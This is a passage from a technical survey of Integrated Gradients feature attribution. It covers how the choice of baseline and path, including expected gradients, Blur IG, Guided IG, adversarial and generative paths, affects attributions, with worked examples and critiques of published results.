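Baseline Shapley has the opposite weakness when a change of coordinates mixes features. Chen and colleagues consider a lender that records late payments either as two separate counts, for short and long delays, or as a total and a count of long delays. They prove that IG gives the group of late-payment features the same total attribution either way, and that baseline Shapley may not. Their model is σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), where σ is the sigmoid, x₁ and x₂ count short and long delays, and x₃ is income. At (0,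 40, 20), with a baseline of zero, the results are approximately:

| Recording of late payments | IG for the group | Baseline Shapley for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Short delays and long delays | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All delays and long delays | 0.8 | 0.67 |

With the first recording, either long delays or income is enough to bring the probability close to 1, so baseline Shapley gives them half each. The second recording splits the same evidence into two features that are each sufficient, so baseline Shapley gives those two features two thirds in total. IG gives the group the same total under both recordings, but its attribution to long delays falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

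The right coordinates can't be determined by calculation. Logarithms are a natural choice if readers think about income in percentages, and dollars are natural if they think in amounts. The choice affects the attributions, so anyone who publishes them should state the coordinates along with the baseline.

### Shifted inputs and the baseline

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised a related objection about the zero point of the data. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. A first-layer neuron computes w·x + b, so if every input shifts by m, changing the bias to b − w·m cancels the shift. The two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients.

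Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should match too, a requirement they call input invariance. The plain gradient passed their test, but gradient times input and IG with an all-zero baseline failed. IG passed when the baseline was a uniform image set to the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value moves with the shift. They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to match. This time IG failed with both baselines, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. They also built a similar shift from a hand-drawn cat, intending to show that someone could plant a chosen picture in an explanation without changing the model's predictions.

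The reply is that the baseline has to shift too, as affine scale invariance requires. If x and x' both move by m, the differences xᵢ − x'ᵢ stay the same. Each point on the new line is an old point plus m, and the second network's gradient there equals the first network's gradient at the old point. The two networks therefore have identical IG attributions for every shift, including the checkerboard.

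Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, reran the experiment and made the same point about fairness. When every pixel moved by 0.5, shifting the zero baseline by the same amount restored the original explanation. Tan reports that shifting the baseline did not restore the explanation after a cross-shaped shift. This can't be a property of IG, since the argument above holds for any m. The experiment probably differed from its description. Tan explains the result by plotting the uncertainty of the model's predictions on images of a single uniform value. After a cross-shaped shift, a uniform image no longer corresponds to a uniform image in the original data, so the curve changes even though the model has only been shifted.

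Kindermans and colleagues are still right that "use zeros" is an unreliable rule for choosing a baseline. Zero is a black image in their first network and a white one in their second, so the two explanations use opposite baselines. In the second network, the white strokes of the digit equal the baseline and get no attribution.

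## Choosing a baseline, or averaging over many

Shifting the baseline along with the data keeps the attributions unchanged, but users still have to decide where the baseline should be. That choice determines what the attributions explain. Suppose a bill equals the hours worked times the hourly rate, and a client pays $30 for 3 hours at $10 an hour.

| Question | Baseline | Attribution of hours | Attribution of rate |
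|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the bill $30 and not zero? | 0 hours at $0 | $15 | $15 |
| Why is it higher than last week's? | 1 hour at $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Why is it higher than a competitor's? | 3 hours at $8 | $0 | $6 |

All three rows are correct IG attributions for the same model and input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats this dependence on the baseline as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline makes the question clear.

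In the last two rows, one feature has the same value in the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this property deliberately. If a lender refuses an applicant, the baseline can keep the applicant's own values for features they can't change, such as age. The attributions then cover only features the applicant can change. The model may still use age even though its attribution is zero, so an auditor looking for age discrimination would need a different baseline.

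For images, the same property is usually unwelcome. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution, so an explanation of why the classifier recognised a blackbird leaves out the bird. By completeness, the other pixels must share the whole change in output. If the bird stands on snow, most of the attribution goes to the snow. This is partly reasonable, because the bird's outline appears only as the snow brightens along the path, but a reader would probably conclude that the classifier had ignored the bird.

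### Common baselines and what they hide

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee compared several baselines on Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. Each has its own blind spot:

| Baseline | Construction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Every pixel is black, or another single colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
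| Maximum distance | Each pixel moves to the farther end of its range | The baseline still contains much of the original image |
| Blurred | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings | Smooth areas get little credit |
| Uniform noise | Each pixel is random | Pixels that match the noise by chance get little credit |
| Gaussian noise | Random noise is added to the input itself | Weak noise leaves the object recognisable |
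| Training image | Another photograph from the training data | Pixels that the two photographs share get little credit |

Sturmfels and colleagues ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images using each baseline, removed the highest-ranked pixels, and measured how far the class score fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, as expected, since that baseline gives credit to the pixels that blurring changes most. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random map. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

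*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also found large differences between baselines. It tested IG on 500 ImageNet images with a small network, ResNet-18, and measured DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input, so changing only the baseline nearly doubled the score. But the test also has to replace removed pixels with something, so a different fill-in value might change the order of the three.

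For text, the usual baseline replaces each word's vector with zeros, which does not correspond to any word. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a zero vector may carry an unintended meaning when vectors encode patches of tissue. The same concern applies to words, because a network may not treat a zero vector as an absent word. Using a real sentence as the baseline avoids this problem, but the attributions then explain only how the input differs from that sentence. If the input is "the acting was good" and the baseline is "the acting was terrible", only "good" can get any credit in a model that reads the word vectors directly.

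For tabular data, the mean of each feature is a common baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that it can be highly atypical. In a data set where half the patients are women, for example, the mean patient has a sex of 0.5. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises the same problem for physical systems, where the mean state may never occur. Its main example is the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection whose state moves between two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables seem unimportant near the centre, where the input is close to the baseline. The paper suggests a seasonal average, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast might suit some questions better.

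### Expected gradients

Instead of choosing one baseline, a user can average the attributions over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients, which draws baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data. A direct calculation would run IG separately for every baseline, so 100 baselines with 50 steps each would take 5,000 gradients. Erion and colleagues avoid this by noticing that the integral over α is also an average, over points spread uniformly along the line. They combine the two averages into one:

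EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x'))],

where E is the average over baselines x' drawn from D and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a random training example x' and a random number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at x' + α(x − x') and multiply each partial derivative by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.
3. Repeat k times and average the results.

Each repetition takes one gradient, which makes the method cheap enough to use inside a training loss. The estimate is correct on average for any k, but its random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k. Its variance is

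(V_b + V_w)/k,

where V_b is the variance of the IG attribution from one baseline to another, and V_w is the variance of the sampled term along a single line, averaged over baselines.

For example, if F(x) = x², x = 2, and the baselines 0 and 1 are equally likely, IG gives 4 from the first baseline and 3 from the second, so the exact answer is 3.5 and V_b is 0.25. The sampled terms are 8α and 2 + 2α, which makes V_w about 2.83. With 100 samples, the typical error is about 0.18, or 5% of the answer, and halving that error takes 400 samples.

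Drawing a new baseline for every gradient is usually a good use of computation. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024) used 32 random baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradients per input, to study models of brain activity. Zero is a poor baseline for these models because a resting brain is rarely inactive. In the example above, this scheme would have a typical error of 0.088 even if it computed each line's integral exactly, because it uses only 32 baselines. Expected gradients with 1,024 samples would have a typical error of 0.055. The grid of steps is better only when the gradient varies much more along each line than the attributions vary between baselines.

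Both schemes need more gradients than IG with a single baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for every method and found that the sum of the attributions converged more slowly for expected gradients. They let the user decide whether avoiding zero attribution for pixels of one colour justifies the extra computation.

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmark scores for a model trained on synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, with a reported p-value of 0.000072. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 18 scores as independent although all come from the same data. Most of the differences were also small. On one benchmark the scores were 3.731 against 3.667, while the plain gradient scored 0.096.

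### The axioms for a distribution of baselines

Some axioms apply to a distribution without any change, and Lundstrom and colleagues restate the others. Expected gradients satisfies all of them in this form:

| Axiom | Version for a distribution D |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance, dummy, linearity | Unchanged |
| Affine scale invariance | Unchanged, provided that the baselines in D change units too |
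| Completeness | The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average of F(x') over D |
| Sensitivity | If the baselines differ from x only in feature i, and their average output differs from F(x), feature i gets a non-zero attribution |
| Symmetry-preserving | Interchangeable features with equal input values get equal attributions, if swapping their baseline values leaves D unchanged |
| Non-decreasing positivity | If the output never falls on the way from any baseline in D to x, no attribution is negative |

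Most of these properties follow by averaging the single-baseline version over D. Completeness, for example, holds for each baseline, so the averaged attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over D. This total therefore depends on the data. In a balanced problem with 1,000 classes, the average probability of any one class should be about 0.001, so the attributions for a confident prediction sum to nearly the full predicted probability. In a balanced yes/no problem, the average is about 0.5, so the attributions for a prediction of 0.5 sum to about zero.

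Averaging over many baselines makes the sensitivity axiom much weaker. The axiom then applies only if every baseline matches the input in all features but one, which practically never happens when the baselines are drawn from training data.

Expected gradients preserves symmetry only with the extra condition on D. Erion and colleagues state that it preserves symmetry because IG does, but they overlook that two features can have different distributions. For F = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), if x₁ averages 0 in the data and x₂ averages 0.5, the attributions are 1 and 0.5, although the features are interchangeable in the model and have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi give the correct condition for the equivalent average of baseline Shapley values.

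### What averaging loses

In a linear model, expected gradients gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its average in the data, so a feature at its average value gets zero. Suppose half the reference patients have a blood pressure of 100 and half have 140, and a model adds 0.01 to a risk score for each unit. For a patient with a blood pressure of 120, the attribution is 0.2 relative to the first group and −0.2 relative to the second. The average is 0, the same as for a feature that the model never uses. At least in a linear model, then, averaging only moves the blind spot of a single baseline from black, or zero, to the average value.

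Gaussian noise centred on the input is an extreme case of cancellation between baselines. The noise pushes each feature up as often as down, so for a linear model every attribution averages to zero. For other models, only the curvature of the function around the input contributes to the total. Users can detect cancellation by looking at the spread of attributions across baselines. This requires integrating along the line from each baseline to the input instead of sampling one random point on it.

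Averaging also makes it less clear what the input is being compared with. Someone who asks why a classifier chose "beagle" may want to know why it didn't choose "basset hound", which might come down to the legs. With baselines from all of ImageNet, the comparison is mostly with cars, birds and furniture, and any feature that suggests a dog can get credit. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. One plausible reason is that the background of a photograph differs from that of nearly every baseline, so the difference that multiplies the gradient is rarely zero there. The points on each line are also blends of two unrelated photographs, which the network never saw in training.

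### Contrasting cases as baselines

A more precise comparison uses a baseline that resembles the input but belongs to another class. *GANMEX* creates these baselines with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images, and uses them to explain why a classifier chose one class over another.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in medicine, where the absence of something can be a sign of disease. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing. A baseline of zeros is close to these values, so IG gives the least credit to the parts of the recording that show the disease. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a baseline to meet three conditions: the classifier finds little evidence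 of the disease in it, it is a plausible medical image, and it is close to the input. A healthy version of the same patient's image would meet all three.

For medical images, the baseline can be a healthy version of the patient's image, which can be generated in two ways. One method compresses the image into a short code and adjusts the code until the classifier no longer detects the disease. The other adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator steered towards healthy examples. On three medical data sets, both kinds of baseline gave more faithful attributions than baselines made from zeros, blurring, noise or training images. Both also worked better than just showing the user what the generator had changed.

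Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They prove that with a perfect healthy version CF as the baseline, only the pixels that differ because of the disease get any attribution. This is just the rule that unchanged features get zero. They also prove that for another baseline b, the attributions differ from the ideal ones by at most

(G + L‖x − CF‖/2) × ‖b − CF‖,

where G bounds the size of the gradient and L bounds how quickly it changes. A baseline closer to CF has a smaller bound, though not necessarily a smaller error, and the bound does not cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump.

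A baseline that changes so little can also hide what the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier partly relies on a label that one hospital prints on its scans. If the generator leaves the label alone, IG gives it zero attribution, and the map shows only the lesion even though the classifier also uses the label. Checking the classifier's output on the healthy version helps. If the classifier still predicts disease, some of its evidence must lie in the parts that did not change.

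Vu and colleagues use real contrasting cases as baselines to explain classifiers of tumour slides. For a slide with a tumour, they draw baseline patches from slides without one. They also change the quantity that IG explains from the score for one class to the squared distance between the class scores at a point on the line and those at the baseline. They call the result contrastive integrated gradients.

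To test it, they started with patches from slides of the opposite class, replaced them with patches from the explained slide in order of attribution, and measured how soon the classifier gave the right answer. Higher scores are better:

| Slides and classifier | Plain gradient | IG | Expected gradients | Contrastive IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph nodes, CLAM | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Lymph nodes, simple network | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
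| Squamous lung cancer, CLAM | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.395 | 0.603 |
| Squamous lung cancer, simple network | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.759 |

CLAM is a widely used slide classifier that learns how much weight to give each patch. Vu and colleagues gave IG and expected gradients the same contrasting baselines, so the gains come from the new quantity and are not evidence that contrasting baselines help. These baselines seem to have helped little here, since IG did no better in the table than the plain gradient, which uses no baseline.

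The squared distance has drawbacks too. With a single score F, its slope for feature i is 2(F(z) − F(x')) × ∂F/∂xᵢ at each point z on the line, so each gradient is weighted by how far the output has already moved from its baseline value. Doubling F quadruples the attributions, which breaks linearity. The attributions sum to the squared change in output, and a positive attribution means that the feature moved the scores away from their baseline values, whether up or down. A patch that lowers the tumour score can therefore look like evidence for a tumour.

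*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) applies IG to the difference between two class scores, which keeps linearity and the direction of each effect. The method still needs a baseline, and its attributions sum to the change in this difference from the baseline to the input. They therefore account for the whole difference only if the two classes have equal scores at the baseline.

### Weighting the baselines

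*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average but gives more weight to baselines that seem to work well for the image. For each baseline, the method runs IG, masks the pixels in order of attribution, and counts how many it must mask to halve the class score. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to this count. If two baselines need 1,000 and 3,000 pixels, their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The weighted attributions sum to F(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs.

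The experiments used six baselines per image: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two images of random noise. Compared with a plain average over the same six, the weighting improved the deletion score on all seven classifiers tested, by 27.31% on average. It also improved the overlap between the attributions and hand-drawn outlines of the objects, by 11.89% on average. The extra masking increased the time per image from 0.60 to 3.45 seconds.

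The gain in deletion is partly due to how the weights are chosen. They favour the baselines whose maps make the model's score fall fastest, which is nearly what the deletion score measures. The overlap with the outlines is a more independent test, and the gain there was less than half as large. Tran and colleagues call the plain average "expected gradients", but none of their baselines were training images, so the experiment does not compare their method with the usual version.

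The weighting also gives up linearity, because the weights depend on the model as well as the image.

### Baselines along the line itself

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average over baselines that all lie on the line from x' to x. A random position s between 0 and 1 gives the baseline x' + s(x − x'). The line from this baseline to the input is the last part of the original line, so its IG attribution for feature i is

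(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫ₛ¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + u(x − x')) du.

The feature moves only 1 − s times as far along the shorter line, but changing the variable of integration to u cancels this factor.

Now average over s. The gradient at position u counts only when the sampled baseline lies before u, so its average weight is the probability of that event, G(u) = P(s ≤ u). The path-sampled attribution is therefore

(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ G(u) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + u(x − x')) du.

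If s is uniform, G(u) = u, so gradients near the input get almost full weight and those near x' get almost none. Multiplying each gradient by its weight in the ordinary IG loop removes the need for random sampling. For smooth models, the error then falls as 1/m with m steps, compared with 1/√m for random sampling.

Completeness no longer holds in its original form. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines, which usually differs from F(x) − F(x'). Sensitivity can also fail. The function 4x − 3x² equals 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but if baselines are sampled uniformly between these points, the average output is also 1, so the function's only feature gets zero attribution at x = 1.

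The weighting also brings back the problem IG was meant to solve. For the earlier network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises only in the first half of the line from 0 to 2, the path-sampled attribution is 0.25 instead of 1. GoogLeNet's score had usually levelled off by α = 0.2, so the gradients that produce most of the rise would have weights of at most 0.2.

Kamalov and colleagues argue that the method makes attributions more stable. If every gradient contains independent random noise, uniform sampling reduces the variance of an attribution to a third of IG's. They confirmed this by adding noise to the gradients of three small functions. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃, the variance fell from 0.0099 to 0.0033. But the method also halves the attributions of a linear function, so the noise is larger relative to them than with IG. Doubling the attributions to restore their size would multiply the variance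 by four, to about 0.013, above IG's 0.0099.

Sampling baselines along the line from x' to x doesn't help with the blackbird either. A pixel that is black in both x' and x is black at every point between them, so it gets zero attribution from every sampled baseline.

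## Choosing the path from baseline to input

A path method needs both a baseline and a path from it to the input. Ward and colleagues recommend the straight line only "in the absence of a more meaningful path choice". Researchers have proposed many alternatives since 2020, partly because the straight line passes through unnatural inputs, such as an evenly dimmed photograph or half of a word's vector, and partly because IG maps are often noisy, with speckles far from the object.

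In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) traced part of the noise to saturation. For one photograph, the class score hardly changed after α = 0.3, but the gradients stayed large. Where the score is flat, the products (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ must sum to about zero, but individual products can be large and of opposite sign. The gradients were also similar at different points on the line, so these products accumulated instead of averaging out.

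Whether attributions that cancel each other are noise is partly a matter of judgement. For F = x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, the attributions are 1 and −1, which cancel even though both are correct.

### Deblurring the image

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaced dimming with blurring. Their method, Blur IG, works as follows:

1. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter until nothing is recognisable.
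2. Reduce the blur in small steps until the original image returns.
3. At each step, multiply each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel, and add up the products.

The heavily blurred image replaces the baseline, so the user chooses a maximum blur instead of a colour. Black pixels can receive attribution because their values change as the blur clears. A pixel changes with the amount of blur at a rate of one quarter of the image's Laplacian, which measures how much the pixel differs from its surroundings. Pixels therefore change mainly near edges and textures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Blur IG is biased towards shape and IG towards colour.

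"Attribution in Scale and Space" justifies the Gaussian filter with an axiom from image processing called causality, which says that blurring must never make a local bright or dark spot more extreme. Among filters that treat all directions and scales alike and change continuously with scale, only the Gaussian satisfies it. A path to a random-noise baseline can create new spots, which may explain some false highlights in IG maps. But the axiom applies only to the pixels, not to the network's predictions. For example, as photographs of lemons became blurrier, the classifier's prediction often changed to "ping-pong ball".

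The path does not depend on the model, so Blur IG keeps completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. It does not preserve symmetry, because two interchangeable pixels with equal values can have different neighbours and so blur differently. Xu and colleagues accept this, arguing that symmetry makes little sense when position matters. Blur IG can also fail non-decreasing positivity, because its path is not always monotone. For example, a bright dot inside a dark ring on a bright background first darkens as the blur grows, then brightens again. Blur IG satisfies affine scale invariance only if all pixels change units together, since rescaling one pixel changes how it mixes with its neighbours. This contradicts Xu and colleagues' statement that path methods always satisfy affine scale invariance.

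A path that gradually sharpens a blurred image lets the user see at which scale the evidence appears. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution accumulated while the image was still quite blurred, but for a Maltese dog, most of it accumulated only once fine detail had returned.

Xu and colleagues tested how well the attributions separated pixels inside a human-marked region from those outside. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a random inside pixel ranks above a random outside one. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738 and IG with a black baseline 0.710. XRAI, which adds up IG attributions over segments of the image, scored 0.836. On 141 retinal images, Blur IG had the highest AUC, but its lead over black-baseline IG was small (0.831 against 0.828). Its F1 score, which measures overlap, was lower than IG's (0.293 against 0.307).

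### Adding large structures first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also moves from coarse to fine, but starts from an ordinary baseline. It treats the difference between the input and the baseline as one matrix per colour channel, and uses singular value decomposition to split each matrix into simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The largest patterns usually capture broad shapes and the smallest capture texture and noise. The path adds the patterns from largest to smallest, and a parameter ω sets how much they overlap. At ω = 1 all patterns grow together and the method is IG, while values near 0 add them one at a time. The default is 0.4.

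The new guarantee is that, at every stage of the path, adding the largest patterns first gives the closest approximation to the full difference possible with that number of patterns. According to the paper, this does not make the attributions more faithful.

A two-by-two image shows what the method gives up. With a black baseline, the decomposition is

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1],

where semicolons separate rows. The top-right pixel first rises towards 2 and then falls back to 1, so the path is not monotone. If the model multiplies the two pixels in the top row, its output rises from 0 to 3 and never decreases in either pixel. Adding the patterns one at a time gives attributions of 3.5 and −0.5, and the default overlap gives 3.375 and −0.375. IG gives 1.5 to each. Non-decreasing positivity therefore fails, though completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance hold,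 because the path ignores the model.

The paper also claims to preserve symmetry, but it instead proves that if rotating or reflecting an image never changes the model's output, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the image. Interchangeable pixels can still get unequal credit. In the image [1 1; 1 0], the two top pixels are equal, but adding the patterns one at a time attributes about 0.28 of their product to one and 0.72 to the other.

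The decomposition adds little computation. On average, an attribution took 1.21 seconds, compared with 1.05 for IG.

### Moving the quietest features first

Blur IG and the spectral method choose a path from the image alone. Guided IG, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, also consults the model. Ideally it would find the path with the smallest total of absolute contributions,

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t)| dt.

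This is a shortest-route problem in which movement costs more where gradients are large. Solving it exactly would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG uses a greedy rule:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives.
3. Move only those features towards their input values, and record each one's change multiplied by its gradient.
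4. Repeat until every feature has arrived.

Each step depends on the previous one, so a graphics processor cannot evaluate the steps for one image in parallel. The path may also move far from the straight line from baseline to input. The user can limit this by placing anchors, points on the line that the path must pass through.

No feature reverses direction along the Guided IG path, so the method keeps completeness, sensitivity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. It satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on gradients, and symmetry because interchangeable features with equal values move together. It does not satisfy linearity, which Kapishnikov and colleagues leave for further study.

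A two-feature example shows the loss of linearity. Guided IG goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), moving only the feature with the smallest derivative at each point, or both if they tie. For F = x₁x₂, the derivatives are equal all along the diagonal, so the path is straight and each feature gets 1/2. For G = x₁, the attributions are (1, 0) on any path. Linearity therefore requires (1.5, 0.5) for F + G. The derivatives of F + G are x₂ + 1 and x₁, and the second is always smaller on the path, so Guided IG moves x₂ all the way first. The product stays at 0 during this move because x₁ is 0. The resulting attributions are (2, 0), so adding a term that involves only x₁ removes x₂'s credit for the product.

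The same thing can happen whenever the path depends on the model, because F, G and F + G may each have their own path. Each set of attributions is still complete, but those for F and G may not sum to those for F + G. A user can then no longer explain "cat rather than dog" by subtracting one map from another, or explain an ensemble by averaging its members' maps. The uniqueness theorems no longer apply either. For example, the proof of the repaired version of Friedman's theorem adds a linear term to the model and later subtracts that term's attributions, which is not valid when the path depends on the model.

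Anchors reduce the discrepancy. With K equally spaced anchors, the attribution to x₂ for F + G is K/(2(K + 1)), which is 0.25 for one anchor and 0.476 for twenty. As K increases, the attribution approaches 0.5, the value IG gives.

Guided IG's attributions also depend on the features' units. If we measure x₁ in units a tenth as large, the derivative with respect to x₁ shrinks to a tenth, so Guided IG moves x₁ earlier in the path. The attributions for x₁x₂ change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), although the prediction is the same.

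On one ImageNet classifier, Guided IG without anchors had an AUC of 0.712, compared with 0.655 for IG and 0.662 for Blur IG. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, scored 0.610, so all these scores fall in a narrow range. On retinal images, Guided IG without anchors scored only 0.619, below the edge detector's 0.643 and far below IG's 0.833. With 40 anchors, Guided IG scored 0.865. The best number of anchors therefore depends on the data. After seeing these results, Kapishnikov and colleagues suggested 20 as a default.

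They also devised a test that needs no human annotation. They took a path from an image through two random points and back to the image, computed attributions for each of the three legs, and added them. They argue that every feature's total should be zero. Guided IG's squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's, depending on the network. But a method can have a low error on this test without identifying which pixels matter. Splitting each change in output equally among all pixels gives zero error, because the changes around a closed loop cancel.

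### Starting from another class

Another group of methods uses the model to find both the baseline and the path. They start from an adversarial example, an input altered just enough to change the predicted class.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, keep the straight line but start it at the nearest point with a different predicted class. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary and so describes it completely. In a ReLU network, the gradient at the input may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if the local linear piece continued forever. Starting at the nearest real boundary makes IG average the gradients between that boundary and the input. Finding the nearest boundary exactly is NP-hard, so they run several standard attacks and use the closest point found.

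Adversarial gradient integration (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021, *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*) follows a curved path. It starts at the input and takes steps that raise another class's score as steeply as possible until the prediction changes, adding up the original class's gradients along the way. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* attributes the method's improvement over IG to combining several such paths.

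Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, aim for a chosen reference image instead of whichever class is closest:

1. Pick a reference image from another class.
2. Starting at the input, change the pixels so that the network's second-to-last layer responds more as it does to the reference.
3. After a fixed number of steps, use the point reached as the baseline.
4. Return along the same path to the input, integrating the gradient of the original class score.

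None of these methods satisfies linearity. IG2, in its usual form, also violates implementation invariance, because its path depends on a hidden layer that can differ between two networks with identical outputs. Zhuo and Ge redefine the axiom to apply only to networks that also agree at the hidden layer, and note that using the output layer instead would make the redefinition unnecessary.

A linear model reveals a less obvious cost. The nearest boundary point to x lies in the direction of the weights, so if F = 0 on the boundary, the boundary method gives feature i

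wᵢ² × F(x)/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

For F = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the attributions are (0.8, 0.2), while the terms of the model are 2 and −1. The second feature lowered the output but gets positive credit. A feature whose value is zero could even get the most credit. The attributions correctly identify which changes would move the input to the boundary most efficiently, but they do not describe how the feature values produced the score. The same squares appear whenever a path follows the steepest slope of the output being explained.

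Using an adversarial baseline mostly replaces the choice of colour with other choices, since the attack, its step size and the target class all affect where the path begins. Supporters stress that nobody has to pick a colour, and *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) argues that defining the baseline this way removes the ambiguity. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that an adversarial baseline can leave artefacts in the attributions. Zhuo and Ge say that a good baseline must resemble real data and that theirs does, but their search only matches the network's internal response, and adversarial examples show that an unrealistic image can produce the same response.

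How much boundary-based attributions differ from ordinary IG seems to depend on how the network was trained. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two was 17.07 for a standard network and between 0.69 and 1.74 for three networks trained to resist attacks. Wang and colleagues explain this by the smoother boundaries of robust networks, though smaller gradients may account for some of the drop.

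### Staying close to real inputs

Some methods avoid unnatural inputs directly by building the path with a generative model. The generator turns a short code into an image, so moving from the baseline's code to the input's code produces a series of plausible images. Enhanced IG moves in a straight line between the codes. Manifold IG follows a geodesic, the shortest route when distance accounts for the curvature of the generator's image space. Other methods generate the intermediate images with a diffusion model.

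Linearity holds if the generator has no connection to the classifier, because every classifier then gets the same path. Linearity fails if the generator was trained with the classifier, as in the medical method Latent IG. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) gives the Latent IG formula as the average gradient along the generated images, multiplied by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. This is correct for a straight line in pixel space but not for a curve. For the function x₁x₂ along the curve x₂ = x₁² from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with x₁ rising at a constant rate, the average gradients with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1/3 and 1/2. The formula's attributions therefore sum to 5/6, while the output rises by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the change to the next image, then summing the products, would restore completeness.

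Realistic paths have not yet produced clearly better scores. In the spectral paper's comparison on ImageNet with ResNet-18, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.150 for the straight line between codes, 0.160 for the geodesic, and 0.159 for plain IG. On a data set of pet breeds, both realistic paths did worse than IG. These results are not decisive, because they depend on the quality of the generator as well as on the path.

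The problem is worse for text, because the points between the zero vector and a word's vector do not correspond to any word. Discretized integrated gradients replaces the line with a chain of real words whose vectors lie between the two ends, and adjusts those vectors so that each coordinate moves in only one direction along the path. The steps are larger than in ordinary IG, so the sum approximates the integral less closely.

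Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from a mask token to the actual word, keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. This avoids sentences in which every word is partway between the mask and itself. But completeness along each line means that a word's coordinates sum to F(x) minus the output with that word masked. Before any rescaling, the word's attribution is therefore just the effect of masking it, which can be computed without an integral. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, both get zero. The integral only affects how credit is divided among the coordinates of a word's vector.

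Coarse-to-fine paths are less suited to text. In a small text-classification trial, the spectral method came close to IG's performance only when the overlap was so large that the two paths were nearly the same.

### Reweighting the gradients

Another way to handle noise is to keep the same path but divide each step's change in output among the features differently. Suppose the output changes by d on a step where the gradient is g. IG divides d in proportion to gᵢ times the movement of feature i. Important direction gradient integration (IDGI) divides d in proportion to gᵢ², regardless of how the features moved. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes this as keeping only the part of the step that lies along the gradient and discarding the rest as noise.

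Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, go further and use the weights

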